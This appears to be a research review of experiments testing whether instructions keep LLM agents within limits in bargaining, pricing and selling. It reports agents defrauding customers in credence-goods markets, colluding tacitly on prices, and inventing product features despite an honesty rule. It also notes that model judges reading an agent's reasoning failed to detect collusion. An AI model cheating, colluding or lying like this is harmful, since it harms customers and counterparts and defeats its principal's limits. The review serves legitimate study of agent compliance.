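An agent shows restraint through inability if it keeps a limit because it could not have profited from breaking it. It shows restraint through obedience if it could have profited, would have done so without the instruction, and held back because of it. The breach rate can be the same in both cases. Comparing it with the baseline helps, but a low baseline is ambiguous, because the agent may be incapable of taking more or may just not be inclined to. An extra condition can help to separate these, in which the experimenter tells the agent to take as much as it possibly can. This table shows invented results for three agents with a price cap:

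| Share of runs above the cap | No limit | Told to take all it can | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Agent B | 10% | 85% | 8% |
| Agent C | 70% | 85% | 15% |

Agents A and B have the lowest breach rates, but only Agent C's results are good evidence that the instruction works. Agent A seems unable to push the price above the cap. Agent B can, but rarely does unless told to, perhaps because of its training, so the limit had almost nothing to prevent. Testing the instruction on Agent B would require a setting in which it would otherwise go over the cap.

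The extra condition can mislead, because a model that declines to bargain ruthlessly even when told to would look like Agent A. A safer test uses a breach that takes no skill. Suppose the principal forbids its seller to charge more than $84, and a scripted buyer opens by offering $92. The seller can break the limit just by accepting. If it replies that it can't charge more than $84, poor bargaining cannot be the reason. Making the same offer in runs without the limit shows whether the agent would otherwise have accepted.

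A counterpart that resists exploitation can also make any agent look restrained. Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price while adding an outrageous clause to the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently spotted such clauses and refused. If a dishonest buyer's agent faced only those sellers, its completed deals would show no exploitation. The size of the surplus can affect results in a similar way. Bergemann and colleagues found that weaker models bargained well only when the surplus was large, so a test with small surpluses could miss what they do when there is more to take.

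Experimenters can also compare the spread of prices with and without the limit. If an agent's prices range from $70 to $95 without a cap, and many cluster just below $84 when the cap is $84, the cap is probably limiting what the agent charges. If the prices hardly change, the agent is mostly ignoring the cap or would seldom have reached it anyway.

An agent's inability to exploit the other side can also disappear when the principal switches to a newer model. The Qwen3 sellers gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities, whereas GPT-6 Sol used similar knowledge to take more at the other side's expense, although it played a different game and had exact values. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 human sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 between agents, reports that the leading agents now negotiate as well as MBA students. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026),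 agents traded books for the company's employees, and researchers then reran the trading with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A firm that upgrades its agent should therefore repeat the whole test, because the old model may have stayed within the limit only because it was unable to exploit the other side.

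## Fairness instructions in bargaining over a price or a sum

A principal who wants a restrained negotiator may write "be fair" or "be friendly" instead of setting a price cap, because it is easier to let the agent work out what that means for the price. Researchers have tested such instructions in single-move games, in games of a few rounds, and in markets where agents haggled over real belongings. Other experiments test whether agents can keep to a numerical limit, but those limits protect the agent's own principal.

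### Splitting ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who can't refuse. A dictator who gives something away is therefore not doing it to secure a deal. The game also takes no bargaining skill, so a model that keeps only half could easily have kept everything. In most haggling experiments, a model that settles for half may have been unable to get more.

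Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models the dictator's role, usually with $10 to divide. They worded the request in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times. Most of the models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28% on average, according to a review of human experiments that the researchers cite. Models that departed from an even split mostly gave away more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5 7B leaned noticeably towards keeping it.

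An instruction to share evenly would have had little unfairness to prevent in this game. But the result may not carry over to a model bargaining on someone else's behalf. The prompt states that the model has $10, so the money it gives away is notionally its own. A model might readily share its own pretend money and still bargain hard for $12 of profit for someone else.

Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt. They used an empty prompt, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones from the commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. None of these was written as a fairness instruction. The short prompts made little difference to any model except Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. The paper is inconsistent about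 Llama, which it also lists among the models that hardly responded to system prompts. Claude's prompt changed very little. The researchers show these shifts in plots, so their exact sizes are hard to determine.

A firm's sales agent will also have a long prompt, mostly about other things. If such a prompt can change how a model shares money, an instruction that works under "You are a helpful assistant" may have a different effect in the firm's product. Anyone testing a limit should therefore use the full prompt the firm intends to deploy, both with and without the limit.

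Small changes in wording strongly affected some models. Gemini gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an even split whatever the wording, amount or unit. Results from a single phrasing could therefore be accurate for the DeepSeek and Claude models but badly misleading for Gemini.

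### Fair, greedy and selfless agents

In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, so a proposer who offers half may be fair or may just want to avoid a refusal. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 of these games with six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The players had up to five rounds to divide $10. The proposer could make a new offer after each refusal until the rounds ran out, and if the players never agreed, both got nothing.

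The system prompt gave each player one of three attitudes: greedy, fair or selfless. From studies of people, the researchers then set the share that each attitude ought to produce:

| Attitude | Share a proposer should claim | Share a responder should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| Fair | 50% | 50% |
| Selfless | at most 30% | at most 40% |

When both players were told to be fair, every game ended in a deal, nearly always on the first offer, and the payoffs were equal. Each agent had to choose a strategy from a list, such as proposing "greedily" or "generously", and it almost always chose one that matched its attitude. But greedy and selfless agents got shares that were less extreme than the researchers expected. For instance, a proposer might label its offer greedy but claim only $6.50, when the researchers expected $7. Scoring only the labels would therefore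 have overstated the agents' obedience. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences limits how greedy or selfless models will be.

The success of the "fair" instruction is hard to interpret because every agent was given one of the three attitudes, so there were no games without an instruction to compare against. The models in the dictator game mostly shared evenly without being told to, so "fair" may have changed nothing here. The greedy instruction could account for all of the difference between fair and greedy agents.

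An instruction to be fair also doesn't specify how an agent should treat an unfair counterpart. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, greedy proposers eventually reached a deal with fair responders in every game. A principal might have wanted the fair agent to hold out for half, or to accept a bit less to get a deal.

Yadav and colleagues report that changing the prompt template had no significant effect on their results. This looks very different from Gemini's response to "BTC", but the studies used different models and changed different things. Incidental wording may also have less effect when the prompt states an attitude explicitly, though nobody has tested that in these games.

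Being fair and being altruistic can call for opposite choices. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B respond to offers of between 10 and 100 tokens out of 100, and tried to make it more altruistic. If the offer is 10, a responder that cares about the proposer should accept, since refusing would deprive the proposer of 90 tokens, but a responder that cares about equal treatment might refuse. An agent told to be "considerate" could reasonably do either.

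Fan and colleagues compared several ways of changing the model's behavior. The simplest was a persona, a short description of the character the model should adopt. They also gave it six worked examples, asked it to reason step by step, or found patterns in its internal activity that correspond to a trait such as altruism and amplified them while it ran. Across four tasks, including the ultimatum game, amplifying these patterns often worked better than a basic persona, but the advantage shrank when the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning.

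A prompt may therefore be able to change a model's behavior more than a one-line persona does. A principal who wants fair deals might do better to show the agent several examples of acceptable deals. Adjusting the model's internal activity requires access that customers of most commercial models don't have.

### Project Deal

Anthropic tested bargaining instructions with real goods in Project Deal, a week-long market for 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices, and how their AI agent should negotiate. Each person's answers went into their agent's system prompt. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's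 messaging platform, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The real market was one of the two all-Opus versions, and participants learned which one only after filling in a survey about all four.

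Participants were randomly assigned a model, so the comparison between models is a randomized experiment. The comparison between instructions is weaker because participants chose their own. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", and another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later classified the interviews by whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining.

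The table gives the estimated effects. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the estimate if there were no true effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received by the seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
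| Price paid by the buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the effect to the $0.95 in the table. (Anthropic gives this figure in dollars but describes the calculation in terms of the fraction of the gap between the asking and minimum prices, so the unit is uncertain.) The prices that people gave their agents may have mattered more than their instructions about negotiating style. Aggressive participants may also have had more valuable things to sell.

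Aggressive instructions may still have had an effect. For buyers, an estimate of $0.56 with a p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way. The instructions could have saved buyers about $3 an item or cost them more than $4, a range that easily includes the $2.45 that Opus saved them. Anthropic has good evidence that the model mattered, but the market was too small to show that instructions mattered less than the model for buyers.

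Anthropic says its Project Deal finding is somewhat in tension with *Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra. People in that study wrote instructions for their agents, and their prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how the agents performed. Project Deal therefore can't support a general rule that instructions make no difference to prices.

More worryingly, people with the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse prices and apparently didn't notice. In the survey, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 to those made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A firm that relies on complaints to learn whether its agent has broken a limit protecting the counterpart might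 therefore not find out for a long time.

### Changing the model and the instructions in Project Swap

Project Swap, Anthropic's sequel from September 2026, compared instructions more directly. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The researchers later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions. The model had a greater effect than the instructions. This can't be due to differences between people who ask for tough bargaining and people who don't, because the researchers set the instructions themselves.

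The weight this deserves depends on which models and instructions Anthropic compared. Replacing a small model with a much larger one is a much bigger change than adding a sentence about tone. An instruction that set a minimum or maximum acceptable trade could have a much greater effect than one that described an attitude.

Project Swap also measured how well agents could predict their own principals' preferences. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents ranked the same books based on their chat. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants. An agent told to cap its share of the surplus must also estimate how much the counterpart stands to gain, and it has even less information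 about that.

### Friendly messages and high prices

An agent can fully follow an instruction to be friendly without changing the price. In Project Deal, a participant named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent sold a toy dog with a long speech about drought and dust storms, and stayed in character while haggling for a folding bike. Anthropic cites this as evidence that poor instruction-following does not explain why aggressive instructions had so little effect.

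Checking whether an agent followed an instruction about tone requires reading its messages. A seller that writes "take all the time you need, the price is $92" has been friendly, even though it would have broken an $84 cap. If friendly and aggressive agents settle at the same prices, that is not evidence that either disobeyed. But a principal who writes "be friendly" hoping to give the buyer a better deal may be disappointed.

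An agent can also follow an instruction without changing the final price. An aggressive buyer might open with a very low offer, as its principal asked, but the seller might hold firm until the price returns to its usual level. Comparing the first offers would show that the buyer followed the instruction.

Friendliness might even help the agent's principal at the counterpart's expense. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, which introduces TERMS-Bench, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models negotiate against a script. The script set its price before another model worded its message, so the wording could not affect the offer. In some negotiations the messages revealed the script's attitude, and in others they revealed very little. Every model earned less when the messages were revealing, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus. The researchers conclude that warm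 messages led the models to concede too much, while messages that applied pressure made them behave erratically. If so, a firm that told its agent to be warm could take more from a counterpart's agent.

### Keeping to a number

It is easier to measure whether agents can keep to a stated price over many rounds, because every agent in these experiments has a reservation price. In their prompt, Bergemann and colleagues call compliance with this price a critical rule and require the agent to identify, recall, calculate and decide, in that order. The agents still face up to ten rounds of persuasion from the other side.

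When a profitable deal was possible, every model broke its own price limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. Cases where no price suited both sides were a harder test, because any deal had to break at least one side's limit. Buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4% of these cases, while sellers broke theirs in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1).

Compliance varied by opponent, which those averages don't show. Each pair of models negotiated 200 cases in which no deal was possible. When GPT-4.1 sold to o3, it went below its minimum price in 23 of them (11.5%). Its average across all five buyers was 2.3% of 1,000 cases, which is also 23, so it must have kept to its limit in all 800 cases against the other four. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 19 breaches, again all against o3, which conceded more slowly than any other buyer.

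Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and also found few breaches. Each of the 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, some against a version of the script that used hardball tactics. The researchers counted a critical violation if the agent broke its own price limit, named a price outside the permitted range or made an invalid move. Seven models had none, and the highest rate was 2.06%, or about 37 negotiations, for Qwen3.6-Plus. Because this rate includes all three kinds of violation, breaches of the price limit alone can't have been more common.

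The best bargainers were not always the most obedient. GLM-5.1 took the largest share of the surplus in the deals it closed, 72%, but had critical violations in 1.33% of negotiations. GPT-4o mini had no violations, but it took 36% of the surplus and closed only about half of the possible deals. A firm would therefore need to check separately how well an agent bargains and whether it keeps to its limits.

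Keeping to a limit is harder when the agent first has to calculate it. In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, an agent can buy a lot of n items at a price p each. It resells each for v, pays c per item to fulfil the order, and pays a fixed overhead of h, so its profit is

n × (v − p − c) − h.

The agent breaks even at a price of v − c − h/n, which it has to calculate itself. If each item resells for $50, fulfilment costs $5, the overhead is $20 and the lot contains ten items, that price is $43. GPT-4o mini lost money on about a third of the deals it closed in this version, though it lost money on none in the simpler one. It is a weak model by current standards, and it missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. Still, a principal who can work out the price limit in advance should probably give the agent that figure.

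### A minimum for the principal and a maximum for the counterpart

All of these price limits protect the principal, not the counterpart. But to keep to the $60 minimum from the earlier example, an agent has to remember the figure and compare each offer with it, much as it does for the $84 maximum.

The tests of price limits suggest how many breaches to expect from forgetfulness and bad arithmetic. When the limit is stated plainly, the breach rate is usually between zero and about 2%, though it rises to around 10% for some older models selling to a very tough buyer. If an agent with a plainly stated $84 cap broke it in half of its negotiations, incompetence would be a poor explanation.

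The reservation-price tests show much less about how an agent weighs a limit against its goal, because keeping to a reservation price also serves the goal. The agent has to give up a gain for its principal to keep the $84 cap, but the reservation-price tests don't require this.

As the buyer, o3 pushed GPT-4.1, the seller, below its minimum price, but the same pressure would have helped GPT-4.1 stay under a maximum. A maximum is harder to obey when the buyer puts little pressure on the price, as with the scripted buyer who opens at $92.

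A cap written as a share of the surplus also depends on the agent's estimate of the buyer's reservation price. With a 60% cap, an honest error of $10 in that estimate changes the maximum price by $6. Reservation-price tests don't have this error, because the experimenter gives each agent its own exact limit.

In the dictator and ultimatum studies, Project Deal and the two tests of price limits, no agent was told to limit its own share of an uncertain surplus or to avoid using a weakness it knew about. Those instructions would bear most directly on exploitation. The "fair" attitude in the ultimatum game comes closest, but both sides in that game know the sum they are dividing, and no group played without an assigned attitude.

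Small changes to existing experiments would fill this gap. Researchers could add "take no more than 60% of the surplus" to the prompt of the fully informed Grok 4.7 sellers in *Who Should Know What?*. This would be a demanding test because those sellers can calculate the cap exactly and, without it, took nearly all of the surplus when they moved first. Every breach would be visible in the final price.

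GPT-6 Sol would be a good model for testing a ban on exploiting a known weakness, because knowing the other side's exact values led it to make many more extractive counteroffers in the same study's swapping game. The experimenter could forbid such counteroffers and count violations directly from the offers, without a model judge.

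## Instructions against overcharging and price-fixing in simulated markets

A buyer haggling over a price knows what is for sale, but a customer of a garage or a dentist may not know what work is necessary, and the seller can profit from that ignorance. Competing sellers can also exploit all their customers at once by jointly keeping prices high. Researchers have tried to prevent both abuses by giving instructions to agents in simulated markets, where the software records every price and service, so researchers can count breaches without using a model as a judge. Some of the instructions almost eliminated the abuse, but many of them replaced the agent's goal of earning money instead of limiting how it could pursue that goal.

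### Services the buyer cannot check

A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Car repair is the usual example, since a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed a new gearbox or a tightened bolt. The expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the repair, and can cheat in several ways. Overcharging means doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one. Undertreatment means doing the cheap job when the customer needs the expensive one, and overtreatment means doing the expensive job when the cheap one would be enough.

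Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulate such a market with language models. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and a solved problem is worth 10 to them. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Experts post a price for each treatment before any customer arrives. Suppose an expert posts 8 for the expensive treatment and 4 for the cheap one:

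| Problem | What the expert does | Expert earns | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cheap treatment at 4 (honest) | 2 | 6 |
| Small | Cheap treatment at 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |
| Small | Expensive treatment at 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Expensive treatment at 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Cheap treatment at 8 (undertreatment) | 6 | −8 |

Overcharging moves 4 from the customer to the expert and leaves their combined gain at 8. Undertreatment also earns the expert an extra 4, but it leaves the customer 10 worse off, because they pay 8 and still have the problem. Overtreatment at these prices earns the expert nothing extra and wastes 4.

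A customer can also stay away and collect 1.6. At these prices, a customer who buys gains 4 on average from an honest expert and loses 3 on average to one who always gives the cheap treatment at the high price. The customer should therefore buy only if the chance that the expert is honest is at least about 66%. If customers expect fraud, they stay away, and honest experts lose business too.

### Fraud rates under four goals

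In each simulated market, four experts compete for four customers, and all eight run on GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. In the free market, an expert can give either treatment and charge either price. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they got, so the expert must charge the price posted for it. Under liability, the expert must solve the customer's problem but can still overcharge or overtreat.

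The experts' prompts differed only in the goal. Some experts were given no goal, and others were told their only goal was to maximise their own payoff. A third group was told that they "only care about fairness" between themselves and the customer, and a fourth was told to maximise the two sides' total payoff. Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of goal and rules. For each combination without liability, they also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in which customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, and 15 in which they could not.

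In the single-round markets, every expert decided how it would treat all four customers before knowing who would come, so the researchers could record planned fraud even when nobody bought. In the free market, experts with no stated goal or with the own-payoff goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. The fairness and total-payoff experts were mostly honest. Customers stayed away from all the experts except the total-payoff ones, who posted very low prices and attracted nearly all of them. Counting only completed sales would therefore have shown no fraud by the self-interested experts.

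Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers started buying. This table gives the percentage rates of undertreatment, overcharging and overtreatment, in that order. The last row comes from an experiment, published by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in 2011, in which people played nearly the same game.

| Expert's goal | Free market | Free market, recognisable experts | Verifiability | Verifiability, recognisable experts |
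|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 100 / 62 / 0 | 87 / 100 / 0 | 100 / – / 0 | 99 / – / 0 |
| Own payoff | 100 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 95 / 0 | 97 / – / 0 | 100 / – / 0 |
| Fairness | 2 / 4 / 26 | 5 / 21 / 25 | 0 / – / 39 | 2 / – / 30 |
| Total payoff | 6 / 7 / 9 | 3 / 7 / 32 | 3 / – / 7 | 13 / – / 7 |
| (People) | 73 / 79 / 8 | 64 / 62 / 10 | 53 / – / 13 | 36 / – / 19 |

A one-sentence instruction about fairness or total payoff cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to between 0% and 13%, one of the largest effects in this field. Letting customers recognise a dishonest expert reduced it far less, because customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them.

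The row with no stated goal is not quite a neutral baseline, because the prompt itself could encourage fraud. Outside the liability markets, it reminded experts that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem, and it asked them to find a strategy for the game. This wording can't explain why results differed between goals, because experts with every goal read the same words.

The fairness experts mostly gave up undertreatment, but they overtreated about a quarter to two fifths of the time. They may have been trying to equalise payoffs, as they were prompted to do. In the worked example, honest service on a small problem gives the expert 2 and the customer 6, while overtreatment gives each of them 2. The payoffs become equal, though the customer loses 4 and the expert gains nothing. In general, overtreatment narrows a gap in the customer's favour when the two posted prices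 differ by more than 2, unless they differ so much that it opens an equal or larger gap in the expert's favour. The average prices that customers accepted differed by slightly more than 2 in three of the four repeated settings. They differed by only about 1 in the free market without recognisable experts, so equalising can't be the whole explanation.

Overtreatment by the total-payoff experts is harder to explain because it goes directly against their stated goal. Treating a small problem cheaply produces a total payoff of 8, while treating it expensively produces 4. Yet these experts chose the expensive treatment 32% of the time in the free market when customers could recognise them.

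Under the liability rule, no expert undertreated and every customer bought. But the simulation made the rule impossible for experts to break, so the result doesn't show whether they would have obeyed it. Experts with no stated goal or the own-payoff goal still overcharged when they could.

The considerate goals also reduced the principals' earnings in the free market without recognisable experts. There, the own-payoff experts earned an average of 1.31 a round, the fairness experts roughly broke even, and the total-payoff experts lost 0.82. Under verifiability, however, the fairness experts earned 0.85 a round and the own-payoff experts 0.54, so treating customers well can sometimes be more profitable.

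### When people choose the agent's goal

The researchers chose the goals in those markets, but Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, let people choose them. About 300 people played the expert in single-round versions of the same market and could delegate their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In some conditions they could also choose its goal from the four above. Most people delegated, and more did so when they could choose the goal. A small majority of those who delegated chose a goal that took the customer's payoff into account. Total payoff and own payoff were the most popular goals, and about 20% chose fairness.

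Those choices did not always protect the customer. Under liability, agents with the total-payoff goal overcharged 92% of the time. This was consistent with their goal, since overcharging leaves the total at 8 in the worked example. A principal who chose this goal out of consideration for customers would have had an agent that routinely billed them for work it had not done. With the same goal in the free market, GPT-5.1 overcharged only 7% of the time, so the goal is compatible with both honesty and fraud, and the outcome may depend on the model.

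The fairness goal failed in a different way. Under verifiability, Claude undertreated about half of the customers with big problems. When its customers were people, this agent posted prices of 4 and 8, as in the worked example. Treating a big problem honestly would have given each side 2. Undertreating it at the posted price of 4 also earns the expert 2, but leaves the customer with a loss of 4. The agent therefore gained nothing by harming its customers, and it made the outcome less fair.

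Claude was less honest than the human experts it replaced. When its goal was its principal's payoff, it always gave the cheap treatment unless liability prevented this, even though it was told in its prompt that real people would win or lose money. Only 15% to 20% of the human experts overcharged, far fewer than in the 2011 experiment, so it is hard to set a single human benchmark for this game.

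Erlei also tested whether 610 customers would favor agents with a considerate goal. In the free market, agents with the own-payoff goal attracted 53% of customers when customers could not see the goal and 11% when they could. The total-payoff agents' share rose from 20% to 58%. Showing customers the goals also raised the market's income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. But the experimenter had assured these customers that the displayed goal was the real one, whereas a firm could show customers one prompt and run another.

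### Adding "avoid collusion" to a profit goal

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game openly agreed on price floors, but sellers can also keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to match any cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is largely legal because the law generally requires evidence of an agreement, so a firm that forbids its agent to collude tacitly is setting a stricter rule than the law.

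In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a model set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each unit costs $1 to make. The agents see past prices and their own sales and profits, and have no way to send messages. At the competitive price of $1.473, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price of $1.925 would earn the two firms the most together. The researchers measure collusion by the profit gain,

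(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. A firm earns 22.30 a period under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so a firm that earns 27.36 has a profit gain of 5.06 / 11.45 = 0.44.

The standard prompt gives long-run profit as the agent's top priority. The restricted prompt keeps that sentence and adds that the agent must "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". This is a real instructed limit, because the agent still has its profit goal. The researchers report averages over 20 runs, with 95% margins of error:

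| Model and prompt | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit | $1.554 | 0.202 ± 0.160 |
| GPT-5.4, and avoid collusion | $1.474 | 0.000 ± 0.041 |
| Small DeepSeek model, maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.442 ± 0.136 |
| Small DeepSeek model, and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 ± 0.283 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 0.013 ± 0.350 |

With the limit, GPT-5.4 priced almost exactly at the competitive level. Without it, the model was only mildly collusive, and its profit gain could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.36, so it is less certain how much collusion the limit prevented.

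The profit gain can be a misleading measure of obedience, as the small DeepSeek model, which has 7 billion parameters, shows. By that measure, the limit cut the model's collusion by more than half, and adding a definition of a cartel ended it. But customers paid 23 cents more with the limit and 40 cents more with the definition. Two sellers who both charged a steady $1.90 would have earned nearly the full monopoly profit. The DeepSeek sellers earned little more than they would have under competition, so their prices must have been erratic or unequal. They also sold about a fifth fewer units than without the limit. The researchers conclude that the extra instructions made the model less rational.

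When the prompt told this model to collude, its profit gain rose to 0.611. The researchers could also make it more or less collusive by adjusting its internal activity while it reasoned, which moved the profit gain between 0.013 and 0.781. A model judge that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% across that range, and six other judges did no better at tracking the change. Checking compliance with a ban on collusion by reading the agent's written reasoning could therefore miss violations completely, at least in a model altered in this way, so prices are better evidence.

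### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

A firm or a regulator could also tell the agents that they are being monitored. In the same experiment, telling the small DeepSeek model that the government was monitoring its behavior lowered its profit gain from 0.442 to 0.278, but saying that the government was monitoring its thoughts had almost no effect. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with stronger measures in the same pricing game. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Garra calculated a collusion index from prices, with 0 again meaning competition and 1 monopoly. The index was 0.569 without intervention. A warning that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and might impose penalties reduced it to 0.242, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven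 runs.

Garra then left the prompt alone and changed the profits that the agents saw. The simulation subtracted expected damages from each firm's profit, calculated as

chance of detection × accumulated overcharge.

Higher prices raised both terms. Nobody told the agents about the deduction, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. The index still fell to 0.080. In a last variation, a third seller joined the market and set random prices near the old competitive level, and the two agents cut their prices below the new competitive level. Neither measure relies on obedience, because both make high prices less profitable for an agent that only pursues profit.

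These figures all come from a prompt that told the agent not to undermine profitability. Garra also tested a second prompt with the same profit goal, plus a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With that wording the index was −0.166 before any intervention, so there was no collusion to prevent. The prompts' indexes differed by 0.735, more than twice the effect of the warning. Both prompts come from an earlier study of GPT-4 by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who also found that the first one led to higher prices. Garra ran each combination only seven times and calls the results exploratory, but they suggest that a firm should look at how it words the profit goal before it adds a limit.

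### A new goal or a limit on the old one

Replacing an agent's goal is different from adding a limit to it. An expert that "only cares about fairness" has no instruction to earn money, so nothing in its prompt favours fraud. An expert told to maximise its payoff without overcharging would give up 4 on every small problem in the worked example by obeying. Erlei and Meub and Erlei replaced the goal in every condition that produced honest experts, and never gave an expert both a profit goal and a ban on fraud. Fraud nearly disappeared in the GPT-5.1 markets, which shows that the model can treat customers honestly when its goal calls for it, but not that it would do so while trying to earn as much as possible.

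In the collusion experiment, an added limit worked with GPT-5.4, so a strong result doesn't always require a new goal. But obeying this limit meant giving up unusually little profit. If both sellers charge the competitive price, neither can gain immediately by raising its own, so an agent that obeys gives up only the profit it might have made by gradually leading its rival to raise prices. Overcharging, by contrast, raises profit immediately, whatever other sellers do. Both sellers also had the same instruction, and the history in their prompts began with prices within 5 cents of the competitive level. If an agent had joined a market where prices were already high, it would have had to start cutting them to obey.

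The same study also gave the small DeepSeek model different goals. When the researchers told it to minimise prices instead of maximising profit, the average price fell from $1.669 to $1.318, whereas adding the ban on collusion had raised it to $1.900. This fits the idea that changing the goal works better than adding a limit. However, telling the model to maximise demand raised the average price to $1.839, although charging less is the obvious way to sell more. A model this weak may not reliably follow either kind of instruction.

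GPT-5.1 would be a better subject because it overcharged 99% of the time in the free market when nothing in its instructions forbade it. Overcharging also takes no bargaining skill, and the simulation already records every case. Researchers could keep the model's own-payoff goal in the credence-goods market and add a sentence forbidding it to charge for a treatment it did not give.

The existing markets show what perfect obedience to a ban on overcharging would achieve, because verifiability makes overcharging impossible. The own-payoff experts responded by undertreating at least 97% of customers with big problems. Liability likewise shows the effect of a ban on undertreatment, because it makes undertreatment impossible. Under that rule, the own-payoff experts posted an average price of about 8 for both treatments, so the customer paid the same whatever the problem was. At those prices, an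 expert could have obeyed bans on overcharging, undertreatment and overtreatment and still taken about 91% of the surplus, leaving the customer a gain of 2, compared with 1.6 for staying away. To prevent that, a principal would need an outcome limit on the price as well as the conduct limits on fraud.

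## Honesty instructions to selling agents, and penalties for lying

The self-interested experts in the credence-goods markets had no instruction against fraud. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied selling agents that wrote product listings for an online marketplace and whose prompt forbade adding false features. Under competitive pressure, most of the features the agents added were false.

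### Invented product features

Each agent represents a brand and edits the listing for one of its products. Product facts, such as materials and certifications, come from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. The agent sees its rivals' current listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then decides which attributes to advertise. An attribute it adds is a fabrication if nothing in the product's full catalogue record supports it.

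The fabrication rate misses some breaches of the honesty instruction, which allows agents to advertise only attributes they can see. If an agent guesses that a jacket is waterproof, the claim counts as a fabrication when the record doesn't mention waterproofing, but not when the record lists it in a line the researchers hid from the agent. The rate is also an average share of added attributes, so an agent that adds four attributes, one of them false, scores 25% despite having broken the instruction. The share of listings that break the instruction would probably be higher.

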